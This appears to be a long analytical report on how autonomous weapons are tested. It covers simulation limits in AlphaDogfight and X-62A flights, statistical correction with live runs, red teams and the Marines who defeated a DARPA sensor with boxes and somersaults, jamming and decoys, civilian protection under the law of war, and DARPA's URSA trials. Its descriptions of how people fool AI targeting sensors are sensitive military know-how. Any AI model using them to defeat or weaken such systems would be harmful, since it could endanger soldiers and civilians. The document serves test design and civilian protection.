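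Human behaviour is the hardest thing to simulate. No equation predicts what a frightened driver will do at a roadblock, so a programmer has to write a rule, and the simulation then tests the weapon against that programmer's idea of how a frightened driver behaves. Scripted enemies pose a similar problem on a larger scale.

When live and simulated runs differ, testers can often find out which kind of error is responsible. They can feed the recorded commands from a live flight into the flight model and see whether it produces the same path. They can also run the recorded camera images through the software and compare its labels with those it gave the artificial images of the same scene. If the path and the labels both match, the error is most likely in the simulated people or vehicles.

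### AlphaDogfight

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. The contest was a precursor to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to build trust in AI for air combat. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and a range of practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that the simplest opponent flew straight and level, like a cruise missile, and the best had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. Eight teams entered, and Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then faced an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won 5–0.

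The agents had far better information than a real aircraft would supply. The simulation gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health many times a second. The agents never had to find the other aircraft or identify it as an enemy. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset whose display the organisers had designed to match what the AI received. That made the contest fairer, but GTRI, one of the competitors, notes that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality.

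The gun was also unrealistic, since it didn't fire anything. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone extending from its nose. Pope and colleagues give the formula, with distance in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance) ÷ 2,500

At 1,000 feet the damage was 0.8 per second, twice the rate at 2,000 feet. The cone extended one degree to each side of the nose, which is about 52 feet at maximum range. An F-16 is about 49 feet long, so an agent could score while pointing to one side of its opponent. The agent also did not need to aim ahead of a moving target, as with a simple laser.

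This simplification persists in recent research. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an aircraft in the firing zone has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed in each step of the simulation. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, so the aircraft has a 4 per cent chance of surviving two hundredths of a second there.

The agents fought under few rules. A fight lasted up to five minutes, and an aircraft lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet. Heron's agent won mainly through accurate head-on gun attacks, which GTRI says fighter pilots don't typically use. According to Defense News (2024), the agents hadn't yet learned the safety rules that stop a pilot from breaking the jet, or the rules for combat training.

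The Next Web (2020) quotes Colonel Daniel Javorsek, the DARPA manager in charge, as saying that simulation is "doomed to succeed" and that the AI might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact". Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's elite F-16 instructor course 5–0, so Heron's win probably wasn't a fluke. But both agents trained in the same simulator and could have learned to exploit the same flaw. The result is good evidence that an AI can outfly an expert when it knows exactly where everything is, but we can infer little from it about an AI that has to rely on a radar or a camera.

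### Into a real jet

The ACE programme had planned to fly the software on small drones before a full-sized fighter. It skipped the drones and saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

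In an example from Shield AI, the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, so the pilots suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to range. Engineers added the rule to the training, and later flights were safer and more precise. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that engineers could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Over the 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The figure doesn't show how much of that work corrected errors in the simulation and how much added features or safety rules.

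The rules also changed for the flight tests. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists new requirements to stay within the aircraft's limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, obey the training rules and keep a clear line of fire. Shield AI describes a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten times the AlphaDogfight floor, and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The separation rule excluded the range of 500 to 1,000 feet, where AlphaDogfight had awarded the most damage. The agents were in effect performing a different task, so the 5–0 score gave little basis for predicting how they would do.

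In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from collision. Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit and never had to take over. Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI won, and said the purpose was to show that they could test AI agents safely. Later that year the Secretary of the Air Force said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", though it's unclear whether he meant flights, simulations or both.

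*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A flights did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The AI must have received the F-16's position from something other than a sensor, most likely a data link. The flights therefore tested whether the AI could manoeuvre a real jet, but not whether it could find an enemy or correctly decide to attack one.

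The Air Force has since begun to fill the gap in sensing. Kohler reports that in the HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared pod to steer the X-62A toward an airborne target. DefenseScoop (2026) counts 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026) identifies the target as a T-38. The agents could evidently follow a real heat source, but following a designated target doesn't require telling a military jet from an airliner. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. The next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, is combat beyond visual range. Sensors will matter more there because a pilot can't check the target by eye.

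### Correcting a simulation with live runs

Testers can do more than note that simulated and live results differ. They can measure the difference on a small number of live runs and use it to correct a large number of simulated ones. For each live run, they recreate the same starting positions, weather and targets in the simulator and run the same software. They score each half of the pair 1 for a mistaken engagement and 0 otherwise. Then:

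estimate = simulated rate + average of (live − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose that mistaken engagements occur in 5 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. The testers then carry out 40 paired runs. The live weapon errs in 4 of them, and the simulation errs in 2 of those 4 and in no others. The live weapon therefore errs in 2 more of the 40 runs than the simulation does, a difference of 5 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated rate gives a corrected rate of 10 per cent.

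The 40 live runs alone would have given 10 per cent, so the benefit of the simulation here is precision. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the testers repeated the whole exercise, is about 4.7 points for the live runs alone and about 3.4 points for the corrected estimate. Nearly all of the error in the corrected estimate comes from the pairs, because 10,000 runs give a very precise simulated rate. Without a simulation, the testers would need about 75 live runs to get the same precision.

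The gain depends on whether the simulation errs in the same cases as the real weapon. The variance, which is the square of the standard error before dividing by the number of runs, follows this rule:

variance of (live − simulated) = variance of live + variance of simulated − 2 × covariance

The covariance is large when live and simulated errors tend to occur together. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the simulation only adds noise. The cases in the table all have 4 live errors and 2 simulated errors in 40 pairs, and differ only in how many of these errors coincide.

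| Simulated errors that match a live error | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 10% | 3.4 points |
| 1 of 2 | 10% | 4.9 points |
| 0 of 2 | 10% | 6.1 points |
| Live runs alone | 10% | 4.7 points |

A simulation can have a realistic overall error rate and still make the estimate worse. Analysts can guard against this by multiplying both simulated terms by a number between 0 and 1, using a smaller number when the simulated and live results agree poorly. At 0, the estimate depends only on the live runs.

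Some weapons will suit this method better than others. If a slow drone photographs a parked truck, the simulator can reproduce nearly the same view, and the simulated and live runs are likely to agree. In a dogfight, where a rounding difference can change the winner, even an excellent simulation may often disagree with the live run.

The pairs must also be a fair sample of the conditions in the 10,000 runs. If the testers fly only in good weather, they will correct the simulated storms using errors measured in sunshine. They also need to keep the paired runs separate from any runs they used to tune the simulator, or the agreement will look better than it is. Since the live runs are surrogate trials, the correction brings the estimate closer to what would happen on the range. If the range has role-players instead of civilians, the correction does not reduce that problem.

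### Synthetic data and automatic scenarios

Simulations also produce much of the data from which autonomous systems learn. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out that real flight data is scarce, costly and often classified. It argues that an agent keeps more of what it has learned when the simulation closely matches the real equipment.

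Have Remy used a different approach, domain randomisation. Its engineers trained agents in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range. They built dozens of agents, tested the best in more detailed simulations, and took at least five into about half a dozen live flights. The agents mostly flew the expected manoeuvres, but one surprised the crew by rolling right and pushing the nose away to turn left, which lifted them out of their seats. The participants concluded that the training method worked, but they weren't trying to measure how often the agents escaped, and so few flights couldn't have measured it precisely. Randomisation also can't prepare an agent for conditions that nobody thought to vary.

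Synthetic images can be useful for training even if they are somewhat unrealistic, because engineers can check the finished software on real photographs. They are riskier as test data. If the same program draws the tanks in both the training and test images, the software can score highly by learning how that program draws tanks.

Other researchers want computers to choose the test scenarios. In computational red teaming, a program runs a scenario, scores the weapon's behaviour, and uses the score to generate harder scenarios. No person could judge thousands of these runs as they happen, so the program needs a numerical measure of how bad each outcome is. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose a way to combine several measures, such as harm to civilians and risk to troops. They assume that acceptable measures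 exist and that a commander has approved them, although achieving this may be the hardest part.

Akay and colleagues weight each measure by how much it varies across the simulated situations. A measure that barely changes can't help a commander choose between options, so it should count for less. But they acknowledge that casualties would then receive less weight if they stayed high in every scenario. That may be reasonable when a commander has to pick the least bad plan, but in a weapons test it could hide the most important finding, that the weapon kills many civilians in every scenario.

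## Do opponents in a trial behave like a real enemy?

A computer that searches for difficult scenarios can only try the moves its programmers allowed, so testers also ask people to play the enemy. People are more inventive, but they don't risk being killed, the organisers may restrict what they do, and they have usually had little time to study the weapon. These differences can make a weapon look better or worse than it would in war.

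### When nobody can die

Most of the evidence about stakes comes from police research. In Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans's *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), seven Dutch officers did the same shooting exercise against a mannequin in protective clothing and against a firearms instructor who occasionally shot back with coloured soap cartridges, marking rounds that hurt. Against the instructor, the officers shot less accurately, acted faster and made themselves smaller. They also blinked about three times as often, according to Li and Cui's *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026).

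The same Dutch group then studied decisions as well as aim. In *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), 36 officers faced video suspects who either had a gun and "shot" or had none and surrendered. According to Li and Cui, mistaken shootings rose from 11.81 to 18.29 per cent and accuracy fell from 83.71 to 78.14 per cent when the researchers switched on a device that could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. The officers' gaze didn't measurably change, and their mistaken shots came about 80 milliseconds sooner than their correct ones. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see.

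This creates a problem for any army that wants to show that its weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. An autonomous weapon that attacked 15 per cent of surrendering role-players would look worse than the officers who faced no return fire, but better than the same officers under threat. If the soldiers in the comparison face no threat, the trial probably makes the weapon look worse than it should.

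Holding a lethal weapon may make people more cautious. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Heusler and Sutter (2022) had German police cadets fire live pistol rounds at a life-size video of a man who drew either a gun or a harmless object, such as a passport. The researchers, one of whom was an instructor in the study, observed that live ammunition seemed to make the cadets more cautious and alert than they typically are with non-lethal equipment. The experiment can't show how large this effect was, because it compared two kinds of training and all 60 cadets in the analysis used live ammunition.

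The two findings are compatible. The cadets held a weapon that could kill but faced a man on a screen who couldn't hurt them, while the Dutch officers faced someone who could. Responsibility for a lethal weapon may make people careful, and danger may make them hasty. A role-player with a laser rifle has neither the responsibility nor the danger that a soldier has in war, so testers can't assume that a real enemy would be more timid than the one in the trial.

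Threat doesn't always change performance. *Factors Influencing Marksmanship in Police Officers*, a 2022 review, covers six studies that compared low and high threat. High threat raised anxiety in all six, but its effect on shooting depended on the officers' experience and training. Li and Cui describe members of specialist arrest teams whose accuracy barely changed, from 81.6 to 81.4 per cent. In *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses*, police recruits walked down a corridor, opened a door and fired six soap cartridges from about 5 metres, first at a mannequin and later at a threatening opponent. They felt more anxious facing the opponent, but their accuracy was low both times and didn't fall significantly. Since every recruit faced the mannequin first, practice may have hidden some of the threat's effect.

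People can also get used to harmless fire. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, divided 27 officers into two groups, one of which practised against an opponent who shot back. That group no longer lost accuracy under threat, and the benefit lasted at least four months. An opposing force that exercises every month may similarly become less sensitive to being shot with paint, making it more skilful but less frightened.

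Records of real shootings, like most of the experiments, suggest that people shoot less accurately under threat. New York police hit with 30 per cent of their shots when nobody fired back and 18 per cent when under attack, according to *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision*. Salt (2016), in *Small Arms, Small Data*, compared 22 data points from combat with 35 from range trials. The trend lines imply that at 50 metres a typical sideways error was about 3 metres in combat and 25 centimetres on the range. Fear can't explain all of that difference, because much of the combat data comes from jungle fighting in Malaya and Vietnam, where soldiers often couldn't see their targets. The range results also scatter widely around their trend line.

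People still feel some stress in a harmless trial. Salt cites British range trials from the Second World War in which soldiers fired anti-tank weapons at moving tanks. The soldiers hit less often when the tank was coming towards them, which they blamed on a "sense of hurry".

All these studies examined people who were shooting. Role-players in a trial of an autonomous weapon are also being targeted by a machine, and no controlled study appears to have measured how that changes their behaviour, so applying the police results to them is an inference. The most useful finding is probably that the officers made themselves smaller under threat, because role-players who don't do the same give the weapon's camera an unrealistically clear view.

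Harmless fire is probably also less likely to suppress people, or make them take cover and stop shooting, so a trial would understate the value of a weapon meant to pin an enemy down. Marking rounds should reduce both errors somewhat, because they sting and lasers don't. But even the "high-threat" experiments used only soap and plastic projectiles, so they measured the difference between no danger and a little pain. Nobody has measured how much more behavior changes when the danger is lethal, because that would mean risking participants' lives.

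### Scripts and free play

In a scripted trial, the staff decide what the opposing force will do. Six role-players might cross a road at the same place and speed in every run, so engineers can compare two versions of the software fairly. In free play, the opposing force picks its own tactics and tries to win. It may find a weakness the staff hadn't considered, but every run is different. If the weapon does better on the second day, its software may have improved or its opponents may have been tired.

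The best-known dispute about free play concerns Millennium Challenge, an exercise that US Joint Forces Command ran in summer 2002. It cost about $250 million and combined live and simulated troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. The American side planned to destroy his communications and listen in on whatever he used instead, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He then attacked the approaching fleet with a surprise salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation.

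The organisers restored the fleet and continued. According to Van Riper, they also told his side to move air defences out of the way and not to shoot at the aircraft bringing in American troops. He gave up his command partway through and complained publicly that the exercise was scripted to produce an American victory. Officials replied that stopping after the first few days would have wasted the rest of the exercise, and that live units had come to practise operations that required it to continue. The command acknowledged in its final report that the constraints on the enemy eventually grew until the end state was scripted.

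It was reasonable to restore the fleet, because the organisers had other things to learn and the defeat remained on record. It was also reasonable to restrict the enemy so that troops could practise a landing. But the later American success is not evidence that the plan worked against an opponent free to choose its own tactics, which is the kind of claim Van Riper objected to. His attack showed that the American plan had a weakness its planners had not dealt with, though a single simulated attack can't show how often such an attack would succeed.

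Suppose role-players in a trial of an autonomous weapon discover on the first morning that it ignores anyone behind a wet sheet. The staff may sensibly ban sheets for the afternoon so that they can test something else. But the report should still include the morning's result and list the ban as a condition of the afternoon's results.

Machines that simulate the enemy can be scripted as well. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, explains that most radar emulators on American ranges and in laboratories only broadcast an enemy radar's signals. They don't reproduce the processing behind those signals, including the logic that protects the radar from jamming. As a result, they don't respond to jamming by changing how they operate, as a real radar might. The office also found that the American units that play enemy air forces have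 too few aircraft, with too few modern sensors and jammers, which limits what their pilots can do even when their tactics aren't scripted.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

An opponent who is free to choose their own tactics becomes more dangerous after studying the weapon. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing sensors and autonomous machines to help a squad notice people approaching. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the analyst Paul Scharre's account of one of the programme's tests, which Phil Root, a DARPA official, had described to him.

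For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide its training data. On the seventh day, the engineers set up a game that a Marine could win by touching the robot without being detected. Eight Marines tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he advanced.

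The system had learned what a walking person looks like, and these Marines didn't look like that. Root said that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, whereas a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. By this reasoning, a trial of a weapon that targets people has to include many more shapes than a trial of one that targets tanks, although a crew can conceal a tank too.

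The result is old. Scharre told Task & Purpose that it didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then. The sample is also small. A system that detected 30 per cent of such attempts would still miss all eight about 6 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent. These weren't all independent, because two of the Marines shared a box. The account also gives no false-alarm rate. The more lasting lesson for test design is that six days of cooperative walking gave the engineers no warning of the failures on the seventh.

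An average score hides this kind of weakness. Suppose a later version of the system faces people who approach in four ways:

| Approach | Share of trial runs | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Walking upright | 70% | 99% |
| Crouching | 20% | 95% |
| Crawling | 9% | 80% |
| Hidden behind an object | 1% | 5% |

The average detection rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its detection rate, which comes to about 96 per cent. That is a fair forecast if real opponents choose their approaches in the same proportions. An enemy who knows about the weakness will hide behind an object every time, so the rate that matters is 5 per cent:

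rate against an informed enemy = lowest detection rate among the approaches the enemy can use

The average is also a poor guide to what engineers should fix. Raising detection of walkers from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.7 points to the average, almost as much as the 0.75 points gained by raising detection of hidden people from 5 to 80 per cent. Only the second change helps against an informed enemy, because it raises the worst rate to 80 per cent. More runs with the same mix of approaches would only measure the 96 per cent average more precisely.

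An enemy may try to cause mistaken engagements. It may want the weapon to hit a bus, for example, because the deaths would embarrass the army that launched it. If the software confuses buses with troop carriers only in one unusual situation, a trial may rarely include that situation, but an enemy who knows about it can create it deliberately.

### Decoys, camouflage and jamming

Enemies have long fooled weapons that rely on sensors. Camouflage hides a real target, a decoy supplies a false one, and jamming drowns out signals that the weapon needs, such as satellite positioning or the link to its operator. If camouflage makes the weapon miss a tank, the attack fails. A decoy in a village square may be much worse, because it could draw an attack to where people live. Jamming can make a weapon misjudge its position and attack outside the area that its operators approved.

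DOT&E reported for the 2024 fiscal year that no American test range had enough emitters and surrogate systems, in number or variety, to replicate a major rival's radar, GPS and data-link jammers. Aviation rules sometimes limit how often ranges can jam or fake GPS signals, and whether several ranges can do it at once. The ranges also lack equipment to record all the radio signals present in a test, so when a system that depends on radio performs badly, testers often can't determine why.

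Other stand-ins are imperfect in similar ways. The US Navy tests its torpedoes against American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones. DOT&E wants more movable vehicle shells with the coatings and camouflage netting that enemies typically use. Simulation doesn't easily solve this problem, because adversaries are developing new threats faster than modellers can model them in detail. Recent programmes to protect ships electronically had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

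These shortages limit what a tester can conclude from a successful trial. A Shadow drone stayed connected through jamming at Fort Irwin in July 2026, which showed that it could withstand the jammers used there. To argue that it would also withstand a rival's jammers, the US Army would need to know how the two sets of jammers differ in power, number and technique. Failure is easier to interpret, because a weapon that loses its way under weak jamming will probably do so under stronger jamming too.

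### Rewarding people who beat the weapon

The usual remedy is a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system. It needs to be independent of the weapon's programme, because people who work for the programme may not want to find a flaw that delays it. It also needs a reason to try hard. The Squad X game gave the Marines a simple goal and let them decide how to reach it. An army could offer money or extra leave for each new way of defeating a weapon, with a larger reward for causing a mistaken engagement than for escaping detection.

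One round of red-team testing isn't enough, because engineers will fix whatever the red team finds and a real enemy will then look for something else. The Department of Defense recommends repeated testing with varied kinds of attack, adapted as testers learn more about the system. It also recommends that red teams keep trying to make the weapon fail after it enters service. Testers can record how long the red team takes to beat each version. If the first takes a day, the second a week and the third two months, the fixes are probably making the weapon harder to fool. If every version takes a day, the engineers are probably just blocking the particular tricks the red team has used.

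The red team's best result can overstate how well a tactic works. Suppose the team tries 20 tactics five times each, and every tactic has a true success rate of 20 per cent against the weapon. There is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one tactic will succeed three or more times by luck, and so appear to work at least 60 per cent of the time. Testers can correct for this by repeating the most successful tactic in new runs and counting only those runs. Free play and scripts work well together here, since the red team discovers the tactic in free play and the staff then script it to measure how often it works.

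Red teams can also exploit flaws in the trial rather than weaknesses in the weapon. A role-player may hide behind a thin bush that blocks the laser simulating gunfire but wouldn't stop a bullet. The lack of danger may also make role-players bolder than a real enemy. Few soldiers would somersault 300 metres towards an armed robot if a mistake could kill them. Evaluators should check whether each successful tactic would work against live fire and whether frightened people could carry it out.

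The Department of Defense warns that assumptions about an adversary's behaviour may not fully represent real threats. Even an independent, well-paid red team has this problem. American soldiers playing a foreign army have American training and probably some American ideas about what that army would do. If they fail to beat the weapon, the result applies only to that team, with its knowledge, equipment and time. The department also notes the cost of staff and facilities, and that repeated attacks cause wear on systems, so testers may need extra ones.

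### Enemies have limits too

One objection is that red-team results make weapons look too weak. The Marines spent six days in front of the sensor, knew where it was and could fail without being hurt. An enemy seldom has all these advantages. If only one of 20 plausible tricks works, someone who tries them in random order will fail nine or ten times on average before finding it. In an exercise those failures take up an afternoon, but in war the enemy may lose nine or ten crews. Survivors may not know whether their trick worked or the weapon broke down.

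Tricks also hamper the side that uses them, even when they work. Soldiers who crawl under boxes move slowly and can't easily shoot, so a weapon that forces them to do this is still useful. Decoys take money and labour, and jammers reveal their positions by transmitting. An army could reasonably buy a weapon that its enemies can defeat only slowly and at great expense.

This objection is strongest for claims about military usefulness in a short war. In a long war, the enemy can capture a weapon, test it safely and tell every unit what works against it. If all copies run the same software, one trick may work against the whole fleet until engineers fix the flaw. Some tricks are also simple, such as the cardboard box two Marines used to beat the Squad X system.

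The objection is weaker for claims about civilians because they can confuse the weapon by accident, whereas an enemy has to search for behaviour that does so. A farmer may carry a young tree across a field, or a family fleeing a town may walk behind a cart piled with furniture. The limits on an enemy's time, money and knowledge don't reduce this risk to civilians.

Testers can build an enemy's limits into the trial. They could give one red team a week and only public information about the weapon, and give a second team three months and a working copy. If the first team fails and the second succeeds in its tenth week, the army learns roughly how much protection its secrets provide and how soon the weapon may need an update. Intelligence analysts would still have to judge which team is more like the enemy, and they may be wrong.

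## Can a trial show that a weapon will spare civilians?

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, protects people because of their status and conduct, but a weapon's camera mostly records their appearance. A farmer carrying a tree across a field, for example, is a civilian even if he looks like a Marine in disguise. A trial can therefore test how a weapon treats civilians only where the staff can simulate people's status and conduct and then score the weapon's response.

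### What the law requires of an attacker

An attacker has three main duties. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to reduce that harm, such as checking the target, choosing a smaller bomb, giving a warning, and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be a civilian.

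Distinction is the easiest rule to score because the staff decide who plays a fighter and who plays a civilian. But attackers must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and the law doesn't set a percentage for how much doubt is enough. Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, conclude that a system unsure of someone's status would have to ask a human operator before doing anything that might cause disproportionate harm. A trial should therefore record whether the weapon attacked, held its fire or asked for help.

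Testers can score some precautions too. They can send role-players posing as a family towards a tank after the weapon has selected it, and see whether the weapon breaks off the attack. They can't easily score the precautions a commander takes before launch, such as waiting until a market closes, because a trial usually begins after those choices.

### People who are hard to classify

A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack while doing so, and a soldier too badly wounded to fight gains it. A person's status can therefore change in seconds even though their clothing stays the same.

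Carrying a weapon doesn't show that someone is a combatant, since farmers and shopkeepers in many countries keep rifles. Unarmed civilians may also look armed. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, describes an attack in Kunar, Afghanistan, in 2011. US soldiers who had come under fire every day for a week saw several people who seemed to be improving a fighting position, one with what looked like a weapon slung over the back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headwear. A useful trial would include role-players doing innocent work that looks this much like preparation for an attack.

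Other fighters deliberately look like civilians. The Iraqi Fedayeen Saddam, for example, fought without uniforms in 2003. Software that identifies fighters by their uniforms would miss them, and software that relies on suspicious behaviour could repeat the soldiers' mistake in Kunar.

A wounded fighter may lie still or crawl, but so may a healthy one trying to get close. After Marines fooled the Squad X detection system by moving in unusual ways, its engineers might reasonably have trained it to notice people crawling. In an armed system, that fix could increase attacks on the wounded. Testers therefore need to rerun the scenarios with wounded people whenever engineers fix a weakness that a red team found.

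The law also protects a fighter who clearly shows an intention to surrender, as long as he doesn't fight on or try to escape. The usual signs are raised hands, a white flag or a dropped rifle, but smoke can hide a gesture, and a man with a broken arm may be able to raise only one hand. The timing of the surrender also matters. A drone diving at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds to reach a target 300 metres away. If its software needs one second to recognise a surrender and the drone needs two more to steer clear, it can't respond in time to a surrender in the last three seconds. The drone could still get a perfect score in a trial where every role-player surrenders before the dive. Testers should vary the moment of surrender and report a separate success rate for each interval between surrender and impact.

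A drone can't take prisoners. If it spares a man who then walks away, he may be escaping, which would end his protection, or looking for someone to surrender to. An enemy may also break the law by pretending to surrender so he can get close and attack. If engineers respond by making the software slower to accept a surrender, it may kill people who are surrendering honestly. A trial needs separate runs for each of these cases.

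Children are hard to recognise by size alone. A child 1.2 metres tall at 100 metres appears the same height in an image as a 1.8-metre adult at 150 metres, so an error in estimating distance can cause a weapon to classify one as the other. Age does not determine legal status either, because some armed groups recruit children.

Crowds add to the difficulty, because civilians and fighters alike run from explosions, and relatives may gather around the wounded much as fighters gather around a commander. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a small convoy for about three and a half hours. The convoy changed direction several times, its passengers stopped to pray, and it ended up about 12 kilometres from US forces. The Americans still took it for an enemy force preparing to attack, and their helicopters caused 23 civilian casualties. CNA reports that the pilots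 stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothing of a kind Afghan women wear. A trial with one stationary role-player at a time would not include the movements that misled the crew or the clothing that led the pilots to stop firing.

### Who plays the civilians?

Role-players move as people do, but most are healthy adults who have agreed to take part and know that the weapon is harmless. Mannequins can be exposed to a live blast and can be the size of a child, but they don't move, and they are cold unless heated. If the software ignores cold, motionless objects, it will spare mannequins for a reason that wouldn't protect a living person.

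Recorded imagery can show real civilians in a war, but the people in it can't react to the weapon, and the testers may not know which of them were fighters. Simulated crowds can be any size, and simulated attacks on them harm no one, but they behave only in ways their programmers anticipated.

Trials probably most often leave out people whom testers can't ethically frighten or easily recruit, including young children, people who are very ill and people with severe disabilities. Some of them are also at particular risk from human soldiers. CNA notes several cases in Afghanistan in which soldiers killed people who seemed to pose a threat and later turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

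A trial may also leave out the people who live where the army will fight. Daniels and Williams observe that data sets capturing the details of a specific operating environment usually don't exist. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines a drone that was tested on typical local clothes but still mistakes civilians for targets when it sees a pattern in their traditional clothing from an angle the testers hadn't included.

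Such an error is easy to miss. Suppose it occurs only within a 10-degree range of directions around the person. A tester who photographs the clothes from eight evenly spaced directions, 45 degrees apart, has a 22 per cent chance of taking a photograph from within that range. Adding more role-players in the same clothes wouldn't help if the cameras stayed in the same places.

### URSA and the search for hostile intent

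Appearance is a poor guide to who is hostile, so DARPA tried to learn more from how people react. Its *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes a programme, URSA, meant to help troops in cities distinguish hostile people from innocent ones before meeting them. URSA was not a weapon, and humans were to make the final decision about how to respond to a threat.

Philip Root, who also described the Squad X test, explained the idea in Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019). When a van speeds towards a checkpoint at 55 miles per hour, soldiers may have 15 seconds to work out whether it contains explosives or children. They can't tell what the driver intends, so they put up a stop sign, then perhaps fire a flare or warning shots, and learn more from how the driver reacts to each. URSA's robots would do something similar on a street, for example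 by telling people to go indoors, shining a laser on the ground or playing a popping sound.

Ignoring repeated signals is powerful evidence of an attack only if innocent people ignore them for unrelated reasons each time. Suppose 80 per cent of attackers and 5 per cent of innocent drivers ignore any one signal. An attacker is 16 times as likely as an innocent driver to ignore it. If each response is independent, an attacker is about 4,100 (16³) times as likely to ignore three signals. But if the innocent 5 per cent have failed brakes, they will ignore all three. If the attackers' responses remain independent, an attacker is only about 10 times as likely as an innocent driver to ignore all three.

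Root recognised this kind of problem. He said that people who stayed outside might be deaf or might not have heard the message over the noise, and that people who threw rocks at a drone might be having a bad day. He added that angry suspects under interrogation are often innocent. He worried that the robots might terrorise the population and said he was "not convinced that it's going to work".

Williams (2019) reports in *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* that four companies began the first phase. Kitware, a software company, says only its team, led by Soar Technology, advanced to the second phase, with field tests planned from 2020 to spring 2022. Ravenswood Solutions, a contractor, supplied 150 role-players to act as hostile and non-hostile people, tracked their movements and surveyed them about the robots.

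The main public results come from *Automated Decision Support for Collaborative, Interactive Classification* (Jones, Bixler and colleagues, 2023). The system it describes used cameras on drones, ground robots and fixed mounts to observe people. Its robots carried out "probes", such as greeting someone, handing out water or asking for identification. The software combined the responses into an estimate of how likely each person was to be a threat and recommended the next probe. A human commander made the final classification.

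In the last test event, the probes that robots launched autonomously covered 65 per cent of the area, below the 75 to 85 per cent that the developers considered ideal. On scales from 1 to 7, commanders rated the autonomous help 3.66 for usefulness and 2.54 for frustration. Jones and colleagues call the usefulness score "slightly above average", but it is below the scale's midpoint of 4. They also found that commanders classified people more accurately in runs where they delegated more to the system, though commanders may have delegated more when a mission was already going well.

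Jones and colleagues score the team by subtracting the percentage of people it classified incorrectly from the percentage it classified correctly. They don't report how many hostile role-players the team missed or how many innocent ones it called threats. In a crowd of 95 innocent and 5 hostile people, a commander who called everyone harmless would score 95 − 5 = 90. A commander who identified all 5 hostile people but also called 5 innocent people hostile would get the same score, though only this commander's errors would put civilians in danger of attack.

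The trials may also have been partly circular. The developers lacked enough data, so they based their rules on expert advice and on assumptions about how threatening people would react to probes. If the people who scripted the hostile role-players shared these assumptions, a good result would show mainly that the two groups agreed. DARPA was still looking for behavioural research during the programme. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2020 the agency invited proposals for a library of ways autonomous vehicles could interact with people to find out who posed a threat.

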